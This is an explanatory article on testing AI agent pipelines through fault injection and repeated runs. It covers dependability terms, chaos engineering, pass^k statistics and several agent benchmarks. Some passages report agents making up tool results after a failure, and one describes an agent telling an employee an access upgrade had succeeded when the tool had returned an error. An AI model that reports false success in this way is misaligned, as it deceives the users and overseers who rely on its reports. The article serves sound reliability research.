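# Breaking an AI agent pipeline on purpose: fault injection and the difference between a working run and a reliable system

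## Agent pipelines, faults and the practice of breaking systems on purpose

An AI agent pipeline is a system in which one or more language models complete a task in several steps by calling outside software, such as a booking database or a mail server. Fault injection means deliberately causing a chosen fault under controlled conditions to see how the system responds. Engineers did this to processors and operating systems for decades before anyone did it to agents. They did it because watching a system run while all its parts work gives little information about what happens when one stops, and the same is true of agent pipelines.

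The difference between a working run and a reliable system is easy to miss with agents. An assistant can rebook a hundred passengers correctly and then tell the next one that a change went through when the booking system had timed out. Its builders would have had no warning from the first hundred runs, because the booking system never timed out in any of them.

### How an agent pipeline works

In a September 2025 blog post, the software developer Simon Willison defined an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* (2024) gives much the same definition. It distinguishes agents, in which the model picks the next step, from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance.

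A language model only produces text, so an agent needs an ordinary program to run its tools. The program sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model then writes either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its input values. For a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text so far and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call, or when the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Many pipelines connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that Anthropic released in 2024.

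The model receives only what a tool returns about the booking database. Anthropic's guide describes tool results as the "ground truth" against which an agent assesses its progress, which is fair as long as the tools work.

Take an airline assistant with four tools: one reads a reservation, one searches flights, one changes a reservation and one sends an email. A customer wants to move a Tuesday flight from Boston to Chicago to Wednesday, leaving after noon. A successful run goes like this:

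1. The model calls the reservation reader with the customer's booking code. The result shows one passenger in economy on Tuesday's 9:10 flight.
2. The model calls the flight search for Wednesday. Three flights come back, at 8:05, 13:40 and 18:20, with fares and free seats.
3. The model discards the morning flight, offers the customer the 13:40 for $25 more than the old ticket, and asks for a yes. The customer agrees.
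4. The model calls the change tool with the booking code and the new flight number. The tool returns a confirmation and a charge of $25.
5. The model calls the email tool with a summary of the new booking, and the mail server accepts it.
6. The model tells the customer that the change is complete. It makes no further tool call, so the loop ends.

This assistant is a simplified version of one that researchers use as a standard test. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gave an airline agent 13 tools and an invented database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with a second language model playing the customer. The assistant's practice of asking for confirmation comes from the same family of tests. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a follow-up, allows one tool call at a time and requires the customer's explicit agreement before any change to the bookings.

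In one successful run that Yao and colleagues reported, the customer turned down two direct flights from New York to Seattle because they were too early. The agent then searched for connections, and the correct booking was a $255 itinerary through Atlanta, paid for with $250 from a travel certificate and $5 on a card. The task was fairly intricate, but the agent's tools were deterministic Python functions that return an error message if given a bad value and otherwise work.

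The benchmark counts a run as successful if the final state of the database matches the one correct end state and the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could pass while breaking the rules, for instance by making the right change without asking first.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computer system, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as near-synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the actual or presumed cause of the error.

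Suppose the flight search reads from a copy of the timetable, and the job that refreshes the copy crashed last night. Since then the airline has moved Wednesday's 13:40 departure to 11:15. The crashed job is the fault. For some hours it does no harm, and Avižienis and colleagues would call it dormant. Then the customer asks about Wednesday and the search returns the old time. The pipeline now contains an error, a wrong departure time in the text the model works from. The model offers the 13:40 flight, the customer accepts, the change tool books it by flight number and reports success, and the email repeats the wrong time. Every tool call has returned normally. The failure is that the customer asked to leave after noon and now holds a ticket for a flight that leaves at 11:15, with an email that says 13:40.

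Returning the wrong time was already a failure of the search tool. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the failure of one component is a fault for any component that relies on it. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where the tester draws the boundary of the system, which has to be decided before counting anything. Avižienis and colleagues also stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system. If the customer had wanted the evening flight, the agent would not have used the stale entry, and the run would have passed even though the search tool had failed.

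An explicit fault comes with a visible sign of trouble, such as an error message or a timeout. A silent fault yields a result that looks normal but is wrong or incomplete, as with the stale timetable. (Older texts can mislead on this point, since Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a component that delivers nothing at all.)

### From radiation chambers to Netflix

*Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) surveys the ways engineers had found to make computers fail on purpose. Some engineers attached probes to the pins of a chip and forced current through them. A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden put a small two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber, exposed one processor to heavy-ion radiation and kept the other as a reference, so that any difference between the two revealed a flipped bit. Software methods, which were cheaper, altered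 a program's instructions before it ran or overwrote its memory while it was running, to imitate the effects of a hardware fault or a bug.

The aim was to test whether a system could detect a fault, isolate it and recover. The choice of method mattered. When researchers in Vienna compared three hardware techniques on the same machine, pin-level injection was better at exercising the error detectors outside the processor, while radiation and electromagnetic interference were better at exercising those in the software. Hsueh and colleagues also pointed out that fault injection covers only the faults someone chose to emulate and can't supply figures such as the mean time between failures, which is equally true for agents. It can show what happens when a bit flips, but field data is needed to find out how often that happens.

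Netflix moved the practice from the laboratory to a service with paying customers. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's working virtual machines at random. It runs only during office hours, when engineers are around to respond. Netflix later added exercises that simulate the loss of an entire Amazon data-centre region.

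Chaos engineering experiments are orderly. They start from a steady state, a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour. Netflix used the number of viewers who start a video each second. Experimenters then hypothesise that this output will stay steady under a particular disturbance. Basiri and colleagues give the example of the bookmark service, which stores the point where a viewer stopped watching. Engineers would make it fail for a small group of users, leave a control group alone and compare the two. If the fallback works, the affected viewers are annoyed to find their film starting from the beginning, but they still watch it. Keeping the affected group small is part of the method. The "Minimize Blast Radius" section of *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the movement's short manifesto, last updated in 2019, makes experimenters responsible for containing the damage.

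### Error handling as the least-tested code

Programmers call the route through a program when nothing goes wrong the "happy path". Basiri and colleagues observe that engineers testing their own code are strongly tempted to stay on it, and cite a study of real outages as evidence of the harm this does. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 failures from the issue trackers of five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They included only severe problems from 2010 or later, had two people examine each failure separately, and reproduced 73 by hand. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system.

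In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software explicitly signalled a non-fatal error and its error-handling code then responded incorrectly. The same was true of 25% of the other failures. A quarter of the catastrophic failures came from handlers that ignored the error or only logged it, and one cluster of 4,000 machines went down because of a handler in which a developer had left the comment "TODO". Yuan and colleagues estimate that simple tests of error-handling code could have exposed the underlying mistake in 58% of the catastrophic failures.

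The study sampled only failures, so its 92% figure does not measure how often error handlers fail. As Yuan and colleagues point out, the many errors that handlers dealt with correctly never entered the sample. The sample is also small, with 48 cases, 21 of them from HBase. The figure covers only errors that the software had signalled, so it cannot be used to judge silent faults. The study still supports testing rarely used paths. In all but one case the developers had anticipated the error and written a check for it, but often they had never run the code that followed.

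Yuan and colleagues had reservations about random fault injection. The systems they studied had already been tested that way, and some of the faulty error handlers ran only after a rare sequence of events that random injection was unlikely to produce. They advised starting from the handler and working backwards to a test that reaches it.

### When a language model handles the error

That advice assumes there is an error handler to start from. In an agent pipeline, ordinary code still handles some errors, for example by repeating a call that timed out. Errors that the code doesn't resolve reach the model as text, and the model's next output serves as the error handling. Nobody wrote that output in advance or can inspect it before it runs, and it may be different next time, which is one reason testers repeat their runs.

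If the flight search times out, the model may call it again. It may also improvise, by asking whether Thursday would do or by offering to keep the Tuesday booking while the search is down. This ability to improvise is an advantage over conventional software, which can only do what a programmer foresaw. But the model may also write out a plausible flight number and departure time that no tool returned.

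*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) measured this last response. Faults that returned partial data led to fabrication rates of up to 38%, while outright denials, such as a refusal of permission, tended to produce an honest report of failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found a similar pattern: agents that were told plainly that the tool had failed reported the failure, and most fabrication occurred when the model had to infer a failure that nothing in its input stated. If this pattern holds generally, agents seem to be in more danger from errors that are not signalled, whereas the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues examined mostly followed errors that the software had signalled.

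Proposals to apply chaos engineering to agents appeared in 2025. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) outlines a doctoral project at Tilburg University on systems in which several agents cooperate. Owotogbe plans to simulate agent failures and communication delays, and later to try the method in the consultancy Deloitte's auditing work. The project is due to finish in December 2028. The paper contains a research agenda and a literature review, but no experiments on agents.

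*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) presents a working tool and early results. The tool wraps each of an agent's tools in a thin layer that can refuse a call, delay the reply, never reply, or tamper with the result, either by scrambling it or by changing it slightly. Iannillo ran five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, on three OpenAI models, for 225 runs. Delays did no harm in any of the 45 runs that tested them. With scrambled results, the agents still got 37 of 45 runs right, usually by disregarding the tool. With slightly wrong results, they got 20 of 45 right, and nearly all of the other runs ended in a confident wrong answer.

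Of the 45 runs in which a tool hung, 15 ended correctly. In all 15, the agent never called the blocked tool because the model could work out the answer on its own. The fault stayed dormant, so these runs count as successes under fault injection but don't show how the agent copes with a hang. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, and the tasks were easy enough that a good model hardly needed the tools. Iannillo also kept every fault in place for the whole run, so a retry could never have helped. The tools could only calculate or look things up, so an agent could not book the wrong flight or charge a customer twice.

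## What repeated successful runs show

Because a model's output can vary from run to run, one success shows only that an agent is able to complete the task. Repeating the run under the same conditions shows how often it fails by chance alone. A tester needs that figure before injecting faults, because a run that fails after an injected fault might have failed anyway.

### How much identical runs differ

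Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues for an agent to fix. They combined three models, two programs for running the tools and two randomness settings into twelve agents, and ran each through the whole benchmark ten times. The same agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst passes. A reported gain of two or three points from a single pass may therefore be luck.

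Some of the sweeps ran at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely next word, but the runs still varied. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests occasionally change a word, and every word becomes input for the rest of the run. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then tried different strategies.

More sweeps reduce the uncertainty, but the number needed rises steeply as the gain to be detected gets smaller. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a true gain of two points takes about 9 sweeps and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

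A steady average can also hide tasks with inconsistent results. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent through 32 scenarios five times, using a mid-range model so that any variation would show. The overall score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale of 100. Yet only 15 scenarios passed all five times, and one failed all five times. The other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average.

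### The bound from a clean record

Suppose the airline assistant has rebooked a passenger n times without a failure. Let p be the chance that any one run fails. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n, and the largest failure rate reasonably compatible with the clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

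The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Twenty clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%, 50 with about 6%, and 300 with about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. The usual standard error formula is uninformative here because it gives zero whenever every run succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that this zero does not establish a true success rate of 100%.

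The bound assumes that every run has the same chance of failing and that no run affects another. Testers can break both assumptions without noticing. If the first run changes the booking and nobody resets the database, the second run tests a different task. If all 300 runs take place on one afternoon while the booking system is healthy, they are something like a single observation of that system's health. A new model version, an edited prompt or a changed tool creates a new configuration, and the old results do not automatically apply to it.

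A record of successful runs is also only as reliable as the check used to score them. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, re-examined 84 passes recorded by a benchmark. For each one, they re-ran the grader, traced where the answer had come from, compared the agent's closing claim with the outcome, and repeated the task. Only 19 of the 84 passed all four checks.

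Then there is the choice between repeating one task and trying many. Twenty clean runs of one rebooking put a bound on failures at that rebooking and say little about cancellations. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of an average score into two parts. With M tasks and N runs of each, it is

(variance between tasks) / M + (average variance within a task) / (M × N)

Only the second part shrinks as N grows. In their simulated example of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while grouping the runs by task gives 7.3 points. This calculation assumes that the 20 tasks are a fair sample of the work the agent will do, and repeating the runs can't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

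### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Two measures summarise repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It comes from code generation, where automatic tests can identify an attempt that works and a programmer can discard the others. Failures in customer service can't be discarded, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with *τ-bench*. It is the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. Testers calculate both measures for each task and then average over tasks.

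Two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time at every task, and another always succeeds at 90% of tasks and never at the rest. Both score 90% on a single attempt, but the first agent's pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%, while the second's is 90%. In general, if the average success rate is m, pass^k lies between m^k, when all tasks are equally hard, and m, when the agent either always or never succeeds at each task.

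The first agents that Yao and colleagues tested fell between these extremes. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others only rarely.

Despite the gap between 43% and 90%, both agents have the same 43% chance of serving all eight customers if each arrives with a different task drawn at random. The first agent can fail on any request, but a second attempt will probably succeed. The second fails on the same tenth of requests every time, so retrying is useless, but a developer can find those failures by running each task once.

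### Two estimates from the same ten runs

Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs, and two common methods can disagree badly. If a task succeeds s times in n runs, the estimates that Yao and colleagues use are

pass^k = C(s, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure, and the second gives the share that contain at least one success.

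*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the measures with an agent that succeeds in 8 out of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight of those trials avoids both failures, so pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Pass@8 is 100%, since every group of eight contains a success. The plug-in estimate of pass^8 instead treats the observed 80% as the true success rate and raises it to the eighth power, which gives 16.8%.

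The plug-in answer of 16.8% is correct if the agent's true success rate is 80%. But a tester doesn't know the true rate, and ten trials of such an agent will often yield six, seven, nine or ten successes. Over many repetitions, the group-counting estimate averages the correct 16.8%, while the plug-in estimate averages about 29%. Milletarì and Kundu attribute this upward bias to the curve of the power function, which makes a lucky high success rate raise the estimate by more than an unlucky low one reduces it.

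Although the group-counting estimate is right on average, it can be far off in a single experiment. With ten trials and k = 8, it is 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after seven. Agarwal and colleagues read their 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten trials are too few to support such an exact figure. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 49% to 94%, and so with a pass^8 from below 1% to above 60%.

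The same sensitivity affects their results for a customer-support agent, which they ran 16 times on each combination of task and simulated customer. When the task was to check whether a refund was allowed, single-attempt success ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, depending on the customer, and pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. A success rate of 0.94 means one failed run and 0.88 means two, so one extra failure accounts for the whole drop in pass^8 from 0.50 to 0.23.

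### Rankings that change with the measure

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, covers retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and two kinds of internal company support. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses MCP tools. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the database so that one run can't affect the next. An attempt passes only if the final records are exactly right, with nothing missing or extra.

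The table gives the six models with the highest single-attempt scores.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed at least once in 20 | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79.1%) | 241 (47.5%) | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91.1%) | 128 (25.2%) | 334 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 440 (86.8%) | 82 (16.2%) | 358 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 449 (88.6%) | 102 (20.1%) | 347 |
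| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71.0%) | 231 (45.6%) | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (93.9%) | 68 (13.4%) | 408 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate on a single attempt, and they resemble the two imaginary agents with the same average. On most tasks, GPT-6 Astra either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. Kimi-K3 passed nearly every task at least once but few of them every time. Kimi-K3 ranked first of the 18 models on pass@20, and GPT-6 Astra ranked eleventh. On pass^20, GPT-6 Astra ranked second, behind Claude Opus 5 by less than the margin of error.

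The fourth column shows the share of tasks with 20 successes in 20 runs, which equals the group-counting estimate of pass^20 when n is also 20. Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimate for their pass^20 figures because group-counting gives zero to every task with a failure and so separates weak models poorly. This raises GPT-5.4 to 30.6% and Kimi-K3 to 17.6%. Their figure for Claude Opus 5 equals its raw share, which suggests that their figures mix the two methods, so the raw counts are safer for comparing models. The top three models rank in the same order either way.

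A high pass@20 is less useful in this kind of work than in programming, because it requires someone to recognise the successful attempt and undo the others. The benchmark restores the database each time, but a company that has refunded the wrong order can't simply start again. The failures also wouldn't have been obvious. Among 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models, 81% appeared to end normally after the agent had called at least one tool that changes records.

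Some of the inconsistency came from outside the agent. The simulated customer, another language model, phrased its replies differently from run to run, and Li and colleagues counted system errors, such as a failed model request, as failed runs.

### Why identical runs end differently

Randomness in the model's choice of words is an obvious explanation for why an agent succeeds at a task on one run and fails on another. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested it against two others, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan. The agents operated a desktop computer on tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times.

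Removing the randomness gave mixed results. When the models always chose the most likely word and ran on a serving method designed to give identical outputs, two smaller models became more consistent, but a third, from the Qwen family, became less so, with its pass^3 falling from 22% to 17%. None of the three became fully repeatable. A model without randomness can also repeat the same mistake consistently. Bjarnason and colleagues had earlier found that one model solved 31% of the coding issues at its usual temperature and 20% at temperature zero.

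Clearer instructions helped more. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to spell out what the grader would check, pass^3 rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Kimi 2.5 improved slightly. The added details came from the grading scripts, which real users don't have, so some of the agents' apparent unreliability was due to unclear tasks. An agent that interprets an unclear request differently on each run will sometimes fail, even if it carries out every interpretation perfectly.

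The evidence on planning is weaker. When agents received a plan distilled from their own earlier runs, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 58% to 65% after two rounds, and Kimi improved less. Claude got worse after the first round and then recovered most of the loss. The method also relied on knowing which earlier runs had truly succeeded.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the desktop's appearance but not the tasks, and Claude's pass^3 fell from 61% to 56%. Repeated runs on an unchanged desktop could not have revealed that weakness, which is one reason a Princeton group scores consistency separately from robustness.

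### Faults too rare to meet

Repeating a task exposes faults that occur often. In one Thinkingbox run, a newly promoted employee asked for a higher level of access to an internal system. The access tool returned an error because the employee already had access at a lower level, but the agent told the employee the upgrade had gone through. The tool returns that error whenever an agent requests an upgrade this way, so a tester who repeats the task will probably see it again.

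A timeout in an outside system is harder to catch. Suppose one tool call in 1,000 times out, at random, and each run makes ten calls. Fifty runs make 500 calls, and the chance that none of them times out is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If none does, the 50 successes show nothing about how the agent handles a timeout. They are not what philosophers of science call a severe test, because an agent that reports every timed-out change as complete would have the same perfect record as one that checks the booking first.

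The 3/n bound still holds in this example, but it limits the failure rate across all runs, not the rate among runs with a timeout. About 1% of runs will include a timeout, so an agent that mishandles every timeout fails about 1% of the time, well below the 6% upper bound from 50 clean runs. At an airline that handles 100,000 rebookings a year, about 1,000 customers would get a wrong booking.

Waiting for the fault to occur on its own is slow. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 2,000 runs on average to see it twenty times. Even if the agent handles all twenty well, it could still mishandle up to 14% of timeouts, at 95% confidence.

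On many benchmarks, a tester could repeat runs forever without seeing a timeout. The tools in *τ-bench*, for example, never time out. When real infrastructure faults do occur, testers may discard the affected runs. Sediqin and colleagues left out runs with a dead sandbox or exhausted credit because they wanted to measure the agent and not the equipment. That is sensible for a study of consistency, but it removes some of the runs that could have shown what the agent does when its equipment fails. A tester who injects the timeout can make the agent face it in every run.

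## Reliability as behaviour under changed conditions

Suppose the tester injects a timeout into every run of the airline assistant, and the assistant mishandles most of these timeouts. The airline still doesn't know how reliable the assistant is, because that depends on how often the booking system actually times out. Engineers therefore include conditions in the definition of reliability. For AI, NIST, the US standards agency, uses a definition from an international standard, which describes reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

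For an agent, the conditions include what customers ask for, how they word it, how the tools behave and how the pipeline itself is put together. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes that banks attach every reliability claim to one deployment, with its model version, tools, access rights and controls. Each claim would list the changes that void it, such as a new model or permission to take riskier actions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) adds the user to the conditions. Two people can run the same program and experience different reliability if one often makes requests that trigger a fault and the other rarely does.

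### Capability, consistency and robustness

Capability is what an agent can do at all. Kimi-K3 passed nearly every Thinkingbox task at least once but few of them every time, so it was capable of far more than users could rely on it to do. Conversely, a program that can only look up departure times, but never gets one wrong, is reliable at that job even though it can't handle rebooking.

An agent is consistent if repeating a task under the same conditions gives the same result. An agent that always fails is therefore consistent but not reliable.

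Robustness means keeping performance when conditions change. A robust agent can still perform poorly. If it completes 30% of its tasks both with and without faults, the faults haven't lowered its completion rate. An agent can also be robust to one kind of change and not another. The airline assistant might retry a search that timed out and check the booking after a lost confirmation, but still book the wrong day because a customer wrote "weds pm" where the test script had "Wednesday afternoon".

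### The failure rate in use

With the conditions spelled out, the failure rate that users experience is a weighted sum:

failure rate in use = sum over conditions of (how often the condition occurs) × (how often the agent fails under it)

The conditions must not overlap, and together they must cover every run. Suppose an agent fails in 2% of runs without a fault and 60% of runs with one, and that faults occur in 5% of runs. Then

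0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.019 + 0.030 = 0.049

The agent fails in 4.9% of runs, and about three-fifths of those failures come from the rare runs with a fault. The measured failure rate would be 2% in a benchmark without faults and 60% in a test with a fault in every run.

A developer can also use the sum to decide what to fix first. Halving the failure rate in faulty runs lowers the total to 3.4%, while halving it in ordinary runs lowers it only to 3.95%. If faults occurred in just 0.5% of runs, the same agent would fail 2.3% of the time, mostly through ordinary mistakes, and reducing those would become the priority.

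The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, under a given pattern of use. If runs are independent, an agent that fails 4.9% of the time has about a 60% chance of completing ten tasks without a failure. At the 2% failure rate from the clean benchmark, that chance would be about 82%.

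Fault injection can estimate the 60%, because the tester can create as many faulty runs as needed. The 5% must come from operating records. The 60% also depends on the mix of faults, so if the tester injects mostly timeouts and the real system mostly returns stale data, the estimate won't apply to the real system.

Zhao uses an old study of nine large IBM software products to illustrate the gap between finding faults and estimating failure rates. About a third of the faults each caused trouble, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A test campaign that finds a hundred faults may therefore have found very few that users will ever notice.

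Short logs leave the frequency of faults uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the weighted sum to an agent pipeline and gives a range for each frequency. If m of M logged runs fall under a condition, its expected frequency lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that represents the tester's initial ignorance. With s = 2 and one fault in 20 runs, the expected frequency of faults is between 4.5% and 13.6%, which puts the failure rate in the worked example between 4.6% and 9.9%. With ten faults in 200 runs, the range for the failure rate narrows to between 4.9% and 5.4%. Ordinary sampling error adds further uncertainty to these ranges.

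Tunctürk and colleagues' pipeline reads hazard statements about chemicals from a European database. One small model made no mistakes in 20 runs on substances with a single hazard statement, but failed 30 of 70 runs on substances with several. They assumed that four-fifths of requests would concern substances with several statements, which by the raw counts gives a failure rate of about 34%. If the share were one-fifth, the same test results would give a rate of about 9%. They had no usage log from which to determine the actual share, and they tested only nine substances.

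### Twelve measurements of an agent

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, a Princeton team instead measured many aspects of an agent's behaviour separately (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They looked for concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other industries where failures can kill people, and settled on four dimensions and twelve metrics.

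| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency: repeated runs go the same way | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness: performance survives a change | Tool faults; format of tools and data; wording of the request |
| Predictability: confidence matches results | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety: the agent keeps to the rules, or does little harm when it breaks them | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of violations |

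Calibration measures how well an agent's confidence matches its success rate. For example, a well-calibrated agent succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score combines the two.

For outcome consistency, let p_t be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t, and T the number of tasks:

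C_out = (1/T) × Σ (2p_t − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time. If one run differs from the other four, the score drops to 0.36, and a three-two split lowers it to 0.04. With so few runs, an erratic agent tends to score too high. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero, but over five runs it will average 0.2.

Fault robustness compares the success rate with injected faults, Acc_fault, to the success rate without them, Acc_0:

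R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc_0, 1)

The cap stops an agent from scoring above 1 when it happens to do better with faults than without.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the airline part of τ-bench. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In separate tests, the team reworded each request in five ways, with typos and abbreviations, changed the format of data and tool descriptions, and injected faults into calls with a probability of 0.2. Afterwards the agents rated their own confidence, and another language model checked for broken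 rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably and recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 and 0.97 for robustness on the two benchmarks but only 0.61 and 0.84 for consistency, according to Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5*, a page of the study's online results.

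Most models scored near the maximum for robustness to faults and to format changes, but several lost substantial accuracy on GAIA when only the style of the request changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks leave little room for misreading because few sequences of tool calls make sense, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead an agent to run a different web search. They call it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but have trouble with rewording.

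The near-perfect fault scores are partly due to how the injector works. In the published pseudocode, when the injector triggers a fault, it retries the call up to three times before returning anything to the agent. The three retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding, so all three fail about one time in ten. At a fault probability of 0.2, only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent, and a run of ten calls has about a 19% chance of including at least one. An agent as fragile as the one in the worked example, which fails 60% of runs with a fault, would still score about 0.89 on R_fault. In addition, nine in ten of the injected faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections, which are easy to detect. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations cover only part of what agents face in practice.

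Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score. They report safety separately, because averaging would hide rare disasters. The overall score is not a probability, so a score of 0.89 doesn't mean an 89% chance of success. They acknowledge that this departs from the engineering definition, but argue that a failure probability needs an agreed notion of failure, a known distribution of requests and fixed operating conditions, and that agents on the open web have none of these. Zhao replies, in effect, that the old definition still holds and the modelling has become harder. Zhao's position looks workable for an airline assistant with four tools and a log of past requests, but it is hard to see where the frequencies would come from for a general assistant that may open any web page.

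### Whether enough capability would settle the matter

Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 did on Thinkingbox. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, since a model that is always right is consistent by definition and can safely express complete confidence. But they point out that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and they expect harder benchmarks to keep it that way.

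Perfect accuracy on a benchmark shows only that the model is right under that benchmark's conditions. The objection works only if the model is right under every condition that matters, and that is what it means for an agent to be reliable.

The objection still has some force. In the Princeton results, calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but consistency did not. More capable models therefore do seem to be more reliable in some respects.

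### Rewording and faults together

The Princeton team changed one thing at a time. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) varies three things together and describes the result as a surface, R(k, ε, λ). The variable k is the number of repetitions that must all succeed, as in pass^k; ε is how heavily the tester has reworded the request; and λ is the fault rate. At ε = 0.1, the tester substitutes synonyms, changes date formats or reorders the request. At ε = 0.2, the tester also paraphrases, adds irrelevant details and makes corrections mid-task. As in *τ-bench*, success depends on the final state of the system.

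Varying everything at once can reveal whether weaknesses compound, which separate tests can't detect. An agent that copes with an odd phrasing in one run and a timeout in another may fail when both occur in the same run.

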